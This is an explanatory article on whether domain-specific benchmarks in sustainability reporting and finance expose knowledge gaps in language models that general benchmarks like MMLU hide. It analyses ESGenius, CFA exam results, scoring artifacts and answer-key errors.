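# Do domain-specific knowledge benchmarks reveal gaps in language models that general benchmarks miss?

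## What would it mean for a general benchmark to hide a gap in knowledge?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many language models under the same conditions to compare them. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from large amounts of text. General benchmarks cover many subjects, from algebra to law, and their makers usually report one overall score. Domain benchmarks cover a single field, such as finance or sustainability reporting, in which companies publish accounts of their environmental and social effects. People who build domain benchmarks often say that their test reveals a gap that general tests miss. This claim can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

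### From answers to a score

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) points out that a benchmark has the same parts as a psychological test: a set of items, a rule that turns each answer into a number, test-takers, and an average over the items. On multiple-choice questions, the right letter earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the score is the percentage of right letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested models on MMLU, the best-known general benchmark, by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A to D and counting the highest as its answer. Newer tests usually let the model reason in writing first, then use a program to pick out the letter.

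A model that chooses at random will score 25% on average on a test with four options per question, and 10% on a test with ten. This guessing level, rather than 0%, is the expected score of a model that knows none of the answers. If a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest, its expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers on a four-option test, but 67% on a ten-option test. The formula is a simplification, because a model that can rule out two wrong options on a four-option question will guess right half the time. Still, it shows why one cannot simply subtract a score on one benchmark from a score on another.

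### What the general benchmarks contain

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 57 subjects, including professional accounting and business ethics, but none is devoted to sustainability. *Transport and Merge* (2026), a paper on combining models, describes the accounting subject as covering financial accounting, reporting standards and auditing at the level of a professional certificate. The business ethics subject touches on corporate responsibility. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice material for professional exams.

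Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version of MMLU, called *MMLU-Pro*. They removed every question that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added new questions, and lengthened most lists of options from four to ten. The filter removed 60% of the original business questions. Most of the business questions now in the test came from a website of worked problems, and one of them is about the annual interest rate on a used car bought in instalments.

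GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, is narrower than its reputation as a general test suggests. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not help much. Experts in the relevant field answer 65% correctly, and skilled people from outside it answer 34% correctly. Developers mostly report scores on the hardest part, a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond.

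*SuperGPQA* (2025) aims for breadth instead, covering 285 graduate-level subfields with at least 50 questions in each. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) aims for difficulty and excludes any question that leading models of the time could answer. According to *ReThinker* (2026), mathematics makes up 45% of the exam's text-only questions, and computer science and biology or medicine make up about 10% each, which leaves about a third of those questions for all other subjects.

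| Benchmark | Questions | Guessing level | Finance and accounting | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 25% | Professional accounting; several economics subjects | No subject; some corporate responsibility under business ethics |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | About 11% | Business (789), economics (844) | No category |
| GPQA | 448 | 25% | None | None |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | Just over 10% | Finance (176), public finance (120), business and accounting management (92) | No subfield for reporting; environmental science (50) |
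| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Near zero on short answers, about three quarters of the text-only part | Economics among its subjects | Ecology among its subjects |

The mix of questions in a general benchmark depends a good deal on what material is available. Freiesleben warns that benchmark builders often choose data because they are available rather than because they represent what is being measured. Even a deliberate effort at balance can fail. The SuperGPQA team gathered a similar number of reference books for each subfield, yet science, engineering and medicine ended up with 77% of the questions because more of their questions passed the checks for quality and difficulty. A new professional field with few published exams will have few questions in any benchmark built from available material.

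Of the five, MMLU is plainly saturated, meaning that the best models have almost no room left to improve. Wang and colleagues found that the leading models of early to mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported scores above 90%, higher than the MMLU paper's estimate of 89.8% for human experts. GPQA Diamond is close to saturated, with leading models passing 90% in late 2025. The published scores for the other three are too old to show how much room today's models have left. GPT-4o led MMLU-Pro with 72.6% in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 led SuperGPQA with 61.8% in early 2025, and most models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out.

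### What an average conceals

A general benchmark can hide a weakness if it has no questions on the subject. None of the five tests has questions on sustainability reporting, for example. A benchmark can also hide a weakness by averaging results across subjects. The scored part of MMLU has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject. A model could fail every question in fourteen subjects of the minimum size and still score 90% if it answered everything else correctly. On SuperGPQA, a model that got every finance question wrong would lose at most two thirds of a percentage point.

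Real models are uneven, though not usually to that degree. GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, where it did about as well as chance. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, on 50 SuperGPQA questions from each of 72 fields. The model averaged 45% overall, but scored 77% in mathematics and 21% in aquaculture.

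Anyone who reads the results subject by subject can see this kind of unevenness, and MMLU's makers recommended their test for finding blind spots. An overall score quoted alone hides it. That score also depends on how the questions are weighted. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) reports two averages for each model, one that counts every question equally and one that counts every subject area equally. The choice between them can change which model scores higher. On SuperGPQA, OpenAI's o3-mini (at its high setting) beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 55% to 48% when every question counted equally, but lost by 48% to 53% when each of the 13 disciplines counted equally. o3-mini was stronger in science (62% to 45%), which supplies over a third of the questions, and weaker in law (46% to 60%) and history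 (37% to 54%), which supply few.

### Four meanings of "gap"

An *absolute gap* exists when a model scores below the standard the field requires, such as the pass mark of a professional exam. A *relative gap* exists when a model scores lower in the domain than its general score predicts. A *rank change* occurs when models rank in a different order on the domain benchmark than on the general one. A *sub-area gap* is a weakness in one part of the domain that the domain's average score hides.

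The invented figures below show how these differ. Suppose the field requires a score of 60%, and most models' scores on this domain test are within five points of their general scores. Half of the test covers climate science and the other half covers disclosure rules.

| Model | General test | Domain test | Climate science half | Disclosure rules half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
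| B | 70% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A has only a relative gap. It scores ten points lower than expected, but it meets the standard, does equally well on both halves and is still the best of the three. Model B has only a sub-area gap. Its 70% is respectable and in line with expectation, but it would still give poor advice on disclosure rules. Model C has only an absolute gap. It fails the standard, as its general score would predict.

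The models rank in the same order on both tests, so none of these gaps changes the ranking. The ranking can also change without any of these gaps. For example, two other models might score 82% and 80% on the general test but 80% and 82% on the domain test, with each model doing equally well on both halves of the domain test. They swap places, but neither is below the standard, more than two points below expectation, or weak in either half.

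Model C matters most for the phrase "gaps that general benchmarks miss". Its ignorance is real, and relying on it may be dangerous, but its low general score was already a reason to expect the gap. An absolute gap is hidden only if the general score gave reason to expect better, and judging that requires a comparison with other models. A drop in score between two tests is not enough. When Wang and colleagues moved from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, models' scores fell by 16 to 33 points because the new test was harder, even though more than half of its questions came from MMLU. A domain benchmark on which every model scores 30 points lower may also just be harder.

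Identifying a relative gap therefore requires an expected score based on data from many models. Much of that score will reflect the general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores. Identifying an absolute gap requires a standard justified independently of the test. A rank change matters mainly to buyers choosing between models, while a sub-area gap matters mainly to users who work in that sub-area.

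### Correlation, rank correlation and standard error

Researchers usually compare two benchmarks by their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the models' scores follow a straight line when one test is plotted against the other. At 1, the points lie exactly on a rising line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Rank correlation applies the same idea to the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it is 1 whenever the models come in the same order on both tests, however far apart their scores are.

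A high correlation between general and domain scores does not rule out a gap, and neither does a high rank correlation. In the invented table, the correlation is 0.98 and the rank correlation is exactly 1, although all three models have a gap of some kind. Correlation stays the same if every model scores 30 points lower on the domain test, and it does not reflect differences within the domain that the average hides. Its size also depends on how many models are compared. If the top two of three models swap places, rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. The same swap among twenty models lowers it only to 0.998, although it still matters to someone choosing between those two.

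The other tool is the standard error. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the possible questions, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. For a score p on n questions, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A model that scores 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The usual rule of thumb allows two standard errors either way, so the model's score on all possible questions could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. On the 50 environmental science questions in SuperGPQA, the standard error would be about 6.5 points for the same 70% score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

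gpt-oss's scores in aquaculture and mathematics are 55 points apart. With 50 questions per field, each score has a standard error of at most about 6 points, so sampling error alone can't explain the difference. But the aquaculture questions might still be harder than the mathematics questions, or more of them might have wrong answers in the key. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal either problem.

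### Why look for a gap in sustainability reporting?

A company that owns 40% of a cement plant may need to work out what emissions to report for it. The answer depends on chemistry (how much carbon dioxide cement-making releases), accounting rules about which holdings count as part of the company, and the law on whether the company must report at all. A question about the plant's contractors would draw on labour standards. A general benchmark may well test each of these subjects separately, but it is much less likely to test the combination or the particular rules that connect them.

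Those rules also change. The European Union adopted a directive on corporate sustainability reporting in 2022 and in 2025 postponed its deadlines for many companies. A model's training text ends at some date and can contain the old rule, the draft of the new one and years of commentary on both. Basic chemistry doesn't change like this, so a good chemistry score is weak evidence that a model knows the current rules. Models also have less text from which to learn the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that people write far less about esoteric branches of knowledge than about everyday situations.

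All this makes a gap plausible but doesn't show that one exists. A model that is strong in accounting, law and climate science might combine them without trouble, or its training data might have included the reporting standards. Only questions on the field can settle this, which is the purpose of benchmarks of sustainability knowledge such as ESGenius.

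## What have tests of sustainability knowledge found?

He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 50 language models on ESGenius, a set of 1,136 multiple-choice questions about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, the three areas that sustainability reports usually cover. Most models scored between 55% and 70%, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.5%. In the published abstract, they write that these scores highlight a "significant knowledge gap", but in the preprint's abstract they write only that the test is challenging. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a test can be hard for reasons unrelated to what models know about the field.

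### How ESGenius came about

The team collected 231 documents, about 19,600 pages in all, from seven sources. They include the climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), United Nations reports on the Sustainable Development Goals, and the reporting standards of the Global Reporting Initiative and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB). The European Union's reporting rules are not among them. A mostly automatic process turned the documents into questions:

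1. A program extracted passages of 150 to 4,500 characters.
2. Qwen Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, wrote one question with four options for each passage. Its instructions called for an "extremely challenging" question whose wrong options were very close in meaning to the right one. The passage alone had to settle the answer.
3. The program added a fifth option, "Not sure".
4. Qwen Max tried to answer the questions without the passages. The program threw out the questions that it got right and replaced them with new ones from other passages. This went on for up to 15 rounds, with the aim of bringing Qwen Max's score down to 50% or less.
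5. The program removed near-duplicates, as well as questions on which Qwen Max's result changed from round to round.
6. ESG experts checked the remaining questions against the sources. They rewrote or removed any that had a wrong answer, unclear wording or a second defensible option.

Researchers call the fourth step adversarial filtering. Because of it, a middling score on ESGenius partly reflects a decision about how hard to make the test. The step also tends to preserve mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and Qwen Max gives the right answer, the program marks it wrong and keeps the question. The experts were the main safeguard against this, but He and colleagues don't report how many took part, how often they agreed or how many questions they rejected.

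Qwen Max wrote each question so that a reader could answer it from a particular passage, but most of the headline scores come from models that answered without it. One sample question concerns what the *Sustainable Development Report 2024* implies about Fiji. The right answer is that Fiji has good internet access but "untracked" spending on research and development. The source is a long table of indicators, in which the entry for research spending is "NA". To answer reliably from memory, a model would need to have memorized that this one entry had no figure, a detail that a sustainability professional would look up.

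### The scores

He and colleagues tested all 50 models closed-book, meaning that the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. They also tested the 43 openly downloadable models open-book. In this test, each question came after the passage Qwen Max had used to write it, so the models didn't have to search for anything.

The table shows some of the results. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A base model has only been trained to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests.

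| Model | Parameters (billions) | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.5 | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 base | 1.5 | 63.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 base | 7 | 65.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 base | 14 | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 base | 72 | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 14 | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemma-3 instruction-tuned | 12 | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma-3 instruction-tuned | 27 | 63.6% | 83.4% |
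| Gemma-3 base | 27 | 21.7% | 52.3% |
| QwQ (a reasoning model) | 32 | 39.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 63.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 66.3% | – |
| o3 | Undisclosed | 72.5% | – |

Closed-book scores barely rise with model size. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only seven points higher, and it scored five points lower than the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1 base, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67.0%, slightly above both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but that lead is too small to mean much. With 1,136 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference between two models is clear only when it reaches about four points. Of the 50 models, 32 scored between 60% and 70%.

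This flat pattern could mean that the knowledge is so rare in training text that even very large models have not learned it, which would support the claim of a hidden gap. The filter could also have produced the pattern, because it removed the questions that a strong model could answer, and those are the questions on which strong models would have outscored weak ones.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model's score is also suspiciously high. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, a score of 54.6% would mean that it could answer about 39% of them all, on a test designed to be hard for a far larger model. It may instead have used clues unrelated to ESG, such as the length of the options or how often each letter is correct. Qwen Max had to follow a template with the correct answer at C, although it was also instructed to vary the position. Counting the letters in the answer key would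 show whether the position varied.

Supplying the passage raised the scores of 39 of the 43 models. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, a small model trained on the larger DeepSeek-R1's answers, gained 16.6 points. In their discussion, He and colleagues name the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 as the best open-book model, but the 12-billion version scored slightly higher in their full results. Even with the passage, the 12-billion version missed about one question in six.

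### Some of the lowest scores reflect format

Gemma-3's 27-billion-parameter base model scored 21.7% closed-book, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four substantive options. Its instruction-tuned version scored 63.6%. The base model probably scored lower because it often failed to reply with a usable letter, since extra training in following requests is unlikely to have taught the tuned version that much about sustainability.

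The scoring program accepted replies that were just a single letter. From a longer reply, it deleted every word containing a lower-case letter and kept any capital letters from A to D that remained. If a model replied, "A company must report this, so the answer is B", the program would keep both the "A" and the "B", read the answer as "AB" and mark it wrong, even if B was correct.

QwQ probably had a related problem. It reasons at length before it answers, and He and colleagues limited its output to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so it may often have reached the limit before giving the letter of its answer. It scored 39.0%, 27 points below the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size. Ignorance of ESG is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two models from the same developer.

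A second run of the test supports this reading. In *ESGPT*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave the same 1,136 questions to 35 models using different software and settings. Some scores hardly changed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, for example, went from 65.8% to 65.6%. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 fell from 65.1% to 24.2%. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so at least one of Gemma-3's two scores is a poor measure of its knowledge.

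The "Not sure" option also distorts scores, because it earns no points. A model that knows 60% of the answers scores 60% if it chooses "Not sure" for the rest, but about 70% if it guesses. The headline percentages don't distinguish between wrong answers, invalid replies and "Not sure", but a chart on the ESGenius project's website shows them separately for every model and question.

### Do the scores reveal a hidden gap?

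The study can't show whether models do worse on sustainability than on general benchmarks, because He and colleagues report no general scores for the same models. They say that results on ESGenius are comparable to or lower than results in other domains, citing a legal reasoning benchmark. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and the filter lowered scores on ESGenius.

The paper also reports no scores for human professionals, so it gives no standard for judging an absolute gap. Nobody has shown that a competent sustainability analyst would get 75% or 90% of these questions right without the documents. An analyst might do worse than the models on questions like the one about Fiji.

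Comparing ESGenius scores with general benchmark scores for the same models could reveal changes in rank, but 32 models fall within a ten-point band, so many of the apparent changes would be noise. ESGenius could also reveal gaps in sub-areas, because every question is linked to its source document and the larger sources supply 100 to 250 questions each. However, the paper reports only each model's overall average.

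### The three questions that no model answered

He and colleagues print three questions that all 50 models failed. If each model had guessed independently among four options, the chance of 50 failures on a given question would be less than one in a million. Models aren't independent of one another, but the figure shows that something drew them all away from the option marked as correct. The cause could be a tempting wrong option, a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

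Question 635 concerns energy service companies, which plan and often finance energy-saving projects for other firms. It asks which factor is most directly responsible for their limited use, according to an IPCC report. The options include weak energy codes (A), a lack of awareness among financial institutions (C), and asymmetric information and split incentives within firms (D). The answer key gives C, but He and colleagues treat D as correct when they discuss the question. They write that the models wrongly blamed regulation or awareness and missed the report's emphasis on asymmetric information and split incentives.

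The printed key and the discussion can't both be right. If the program used C as the key, no model can have blamed awareness, because that answer would have counted as correct. Any model that chose D would then have lost a mark for giving the answer that He and colleagues attribute to the report. If the program used D, the models did fail, and the printed key is a misprint.

Question 1006 asks for a *necessary* condition for an injury or illness to count as a recordable incident under SASB's standard for the chemicals industry. The answer key gives B, which says that a licensed healthcare professional must have diagnosed it, regardless of its effect on the employee's work. This seems to conflict with the rule that US employers follow, under which a work-related injury is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer, medical treatment beyond first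 aid, or loss of consciousness. A significant injury diagnosed by a physician or other licensed professional is also recordable, even if none of those outcomes follows. Diagnosis is therefore not necessary under the US rule, since an injury at work that causes an employee to miss a day is recordable without it.

None of the four options is a necessary condition under the US rule. Options A, B and D each present some of the routes as the only ones, and option C adds a condition about where the injury happened. The answer key could still be right, but only if the SASB standard defines the term differently and requires a diagnosis in every case.

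Question 432 may be sound. It asks which statement about renewable energy matches a 2024 UN report, and the correct answer is listed as the one saying that landlocked developing countries have more renewable capacity per person than small island ones. This is a detail from a single year's report, and failing to recall it is weak evidence of whether a model can help a company report its emissions.

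These three questions are extreme cases, so they can't show how common faults are in the other 1,133. Other researchers have found problems elsewhere in the test. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about monitoring and evaluation in climate action plans for which the source text partly supports at least two of the four options. Lee and Kim print a question about why the International Sustainability Standards Board rejected a hierarchical structure for digitally tagging reports. Two GPT models and two DeepSeek models chose the same option, that tagged information would become fragmented and lose its context. The answer in the key is that regulators might require different levels of detail, which would make the data inconsistent. Lee and Kim accept the key but call the models' choice plausible.

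### Newer models on the same questions

Lee and Kim tested several models that came out after the original study. GPT-5.1 scored 72.9%, GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 68.1%. GPT-5.1 beat o3's earlier score by four questions out of 1,136. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so this comparison doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Leading models passed 90% on GPQA Diamond in late 2025, so a lack of progress on ESGenius could indicate a relative gap in sustainability knowledge. But scores could also level off well below 100%, even as models improve, because part of the answer key is wrong or because many questions depend on details that nobody would memorise.

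Open-book results give some idea of how high scores on ESGenius can go. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks each question into small factual claims, has four copies of a model generate arguments for or against them, and then writes a program to produce the answer. Given the source passage for each ESGenius question, the system scored 86.9% with Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters), 85.1% with Gemma-4 (31 billion) and 85.3% with Qwen-3.5 (9 billion).

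Abdallah and colleagues report that their best result beat o3's 72.5% by 14 points, but their score was open-book and o3's was closed-book. The fairer comparison is with the best earlier open-book score, 83.8%, which their system beat by 3 points while calling its model six to ten times per question. All three versions still missed about one question in seven when given the relevant text. Some of those misses must be reading errors, and others may be faults in the questions.

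### Questions from a professional certificate

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid ambiguous questions by starting from material that people had written for other people. Their January 2026 benchmark has three levels. The first has 132 questions from practice papers for the CFA Institute's certificate in ESG investing, a qualification for finance professionals. The second has 114 tasks that take three to five steps, such as working out a carbon footprint or comparing company documents, and some include audio or video files. The third asks for 45 full analytical reports. The team checked by hand that every question in the first two levels has exactly one right answer.

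Twenty commercial models scored between 77% and 90% on the first level and between 58% and 71% on the second. Six of them also have closed-book scores on ESGenius:

| Model | ESGenius | Certificate practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| o3 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.9% | 80.3% |

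The ESGenius scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 come from Lee and Kim, and the other four from He and colleagues. On average, the six models scored 15 points higher on the practice questions than on ESGenius. Both tests are about ESG, so how much the models seem to know about it depends heavily on the test used. The practice questions may overstate the models' knowledge, since they cover basic concepts, some are true-or-false questions that can be guessed correctly half the time, and copies may have been in the models' training data. Even so, given these results, ESGenius alone is weak evidence that the models are ignorant of the field.

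The first level is the best candidate among these tests for measuring an absolute gap in knowledge, because a professional qualification has a standard that doesn't depend on the models. Measuring that gap would require comparing the models' scores with the certificate's pass mark, ideally on a complete exam. The level's 132 questions are too few to show much about rank changes, because a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points and most of the 20 models scored within a few questions of several others.

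Scores on the second level are lower, but its questions also require models to search, calculate and handle several kinds of file. A model that can't process an audio recording will fail a question about it, however much it knows about carbon accounting. Zhao and colleagues' own system, which divides the work among specialised agents equipped with tools for these tasks, scored 77% on the second level, six points above the best single model. On the first level, it only tied with the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90%. These results are consistent with the second level depending more on tools and how the work is organised than on knowledge of ESG.

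The third level has no answer key, so four language models graded the reports. Their average grades had a correlation of 0.55 with those of human experts, so a linear fit explains about 30% of the variation in the experts' grades. That is too little to establish how far a report falls short of a professional standard.

### Reading company reports

Other tests ask about the contents of particular companies' sustainability reports. A poor result on these tests might mean that a model can't find or use information, even if it knows the field well.

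*ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about real reports, with answers that human annotators had checked. Labels show whether the report supports a model's answer or the model made something up. The team found that models made things up much less often when prompts or training examples led them through the reasoning step by step than when they were given ordinary prompts or trained on the answers alone. The improvement carried over to question sets outside ESG, which suggests that at least part of the weakness was general. ESG-Bench could show an absolute gap in reading reports if users first set an acceptable rate of unsupported answers, but it can't show whether a model knows the reporting standards.

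A test with almost the same name, *ESGBench* (2025), uses questions that a program generated from company reports. The system under test had to find the relevant passage before answering. Its answers matched the expected wording exactly 21% of the time, but scored 55% on a looser measure that credits partial overlap, so the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Its accuracy on numerical answers was 45%. A low score could also come from a failed search, so these results don't isolate any of the four kinds of gap.

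*GRI-QA* (2025) compares models with people on questions about tables from corporate reports. The models did significantly worse, especially on questions that took several steps. Human performance provides a standard that ESGenius lacks, so this result is evidence of an absolute gap. But the gap is in reasoning over tables, and it may be just as large for tables on other subjects.

### ESGPT and learning how the annotators label

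Lee and Kim's main project was to train a specialised model, ESGPT, and build a broad test for it. They made the model by training Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 30,000 examples. The test, ESGU-Bench, combines existing datasets into 9,514 items in six categories. In five of them, a model has to classify text: whether it concerns ESG, which topic it belongs to, whether it contains a commitment, what impact an event will have, and whether evidence supports a claim. The sixth is ESGenius.

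ESGPT averaged 67.0% across the six categories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came second with 65.8%, and GPT-5.1 averaged 63%. Lee and Kim argue that "strong performance on general benchmarks does not necessarily indicate ESG understanding", but they report no general scores, so their results can't establish a relative gap. One result suggests a rank change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than five times its size, by almost two points, and on this many items the difference is probably not due to chance. Confirming a rank change would require evidence that Pro scores higher on general tests.

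Format problems affect this test as well. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 0% at deciding whether text concerns ESG, even though most of the choices are between two labels and random guessing would score far higher. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation scored 65% on ESGenius but 5% on checking claims. Lee and Kim allowed only 256 tokens for classification tasks, which may be too few for a model that reasons before it answers.

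The six separate scores mostly compare kinds of task rather than parts of the field, so they are less suited to finding gaps in sub-areas than they appear. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 79% at recognising ESG text and 50% at sorting it by topic. The second task often involves choosing among many labels instead of two, so the lower score may not mean that GPT-5.1 knows less about the topics.

Specialised training raised ESGPT's scores by about 11 points over the model it started from, both at recognising ESG text and at sorting it by topic. The gain was only 3.6 points on ESGenius, the category closest to a knowledge test, and this was the smallest gain of the six categories. The training seems to have taught the model more about how annotators apply their labels than about the facts of sustainability.

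One of Lee and Kim's examples shows the difference. A news item reports that the investment company A.P. Møller has bought Faerch, a maker of recyclable food packaging, and the models have to rate the impact as low, medium or high. The annotators chose "high", as did ESGPT. The two GPT models answered "low" and the two DeepSeek models "medium". No reporting standard determines which label is right, so a model could answer every question about the field's standards correctly and still choose a different label from the annotators.

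## What have tests of financial knowledge found?

Finance has professional exams with pass marks, so researchers can look for an absolute gap more easily there than in sustainability reporting. Recent models score well above the pass mark on most of these exams. They do worse on tests that require working through long documents, but those tests also require searching, calculation and particular output formats, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks financial knowledge.

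### The three levels of the CFA exam

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme is a qualification for investment professionals. Level I has standalone multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III has both case questions and written answers. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 questions from eight mock exams. The mock exams came from official practice material for the first two levels and from a commercial provider for the third. The table shows how eight of the models scored when told to reason step by step.

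| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
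| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

ChatGPT failed all three levels, and the other seven models passed them all. Level I required a score of 70% overall and at least 60% in each topic. Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in each topic, and Level III required an average of 63% across its two parts.

These pass marks are estimates, and other researchers use different ones for Level III. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) set the mark at 65%, which all seven models would also reach. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) used a stricter rule, requiring 60% overall and 50% in every topic. On the 12 multiple-choice questions about performance measurement, a Level III topic, GPT-5 got 3 right, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 got 5 each, so all four would fail the multiple-choice part under that rule.

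This could be a gap in the models' knowledge of this sub-area, but the questions may be flawed. CFA questions have three options, so a model that guessed would get 4 of the 12 right on average. The much older GPT-4 got 8 right, more than any of the six newest models.

The essay scores are also uncertain, because they were given by a language model, o4-mini, and such graders tend to favour long answers. However, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* reports that leading models passed Level III whether a model or a human CFA expert graded their essays.

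### Ethics is harder for the models than calculation

The six newest models together made only one error on quantitative methods across Levels I and II. They did much worse on ethics. At Level I, they got 11% of ethics questions wrong on average, compared with 4% of other questions. At Level II, the figures were 28% and 7%.

Grok 4 scored 86% overall at Level II, but this average hides a large gap between ethics, where it scored 54%, and everything else, where it scored 91%. The ethics score has a standard error of about 10 points because there were only 24 ethics questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

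The ethics questions require candidates to apply the CFA Institute's professional standards to a case. In one, an analyst and his supervisor design a portfolio model for their personal use. Their employer's research director says it doesn't meet the firm's needs, so they sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the standards by not getting written consent first. According to the answer key, neither had. Patel and colleagues note that GPT-5 identified the relevant areas of the standards, so if the key is right, its mistake was in applying them.

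High marks limit how large a relative gap can be, because no expected score can exceed 100%. A model that scores 97% is at most three points below expectation. The Level I results therefore leave little room for a relative gap in the material Level I covers, unless the models had already seen the questions. The mock exams were behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues couldn't rule out that paraphrased versions had reached the training data.

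### A hard set with missing information

Models score lower on larger collections of exam questions. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,198 questions from preparation material for the CFA exams and the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exam. The best of 17 models scored 85.3% overall. On the 1,437 questions the team classed as hard, the best score was 34.7%, about what a model would get by guessing among three options.

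Part of this apparent gap comes from questions that are missing information. Exam questions often share a case description or a table, which can get lost when someone splits the case into separate questions. Lin and colleagues found that 1,065 of the hard questions, or 74%, lacked information needed to answer them. On the other 372, the best score rose to 54.6%. That score is still low partly because the team classed a question as hard only if no more than about a third of the models answered it correctly.

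All 17 models failed the same 188 questions, but only 47 of those included all the information needed to answer them. These 47 are much better candidates for a shared gap in knowledge than the full set.

### Models that tie on one finance test can be far apart on another

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,993 questions in eight sets. Three of the sets imitate the levels of the CFA exam. Others cover technical analysis (predicting prices from past trading patterns) and derivatives (contracts, such as options, whose value depends on another asset). The team also tested the models on FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA, three older benchmarks with questions about company reports.

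| Model | Company reports (three older tests) | CFA-like Level 1 | CFA-like Level 2 | CFA-like Level 3 | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 89.8% | 91.8% | 82.4% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9% | 87.4% | 88.7% | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8% | 73.2% | 69.6% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1% | 77.2% | 56.7% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
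| Mistral Small 3.2 | 85.6% | 60.3% | 50.5% | 52.8% | 41.4% |
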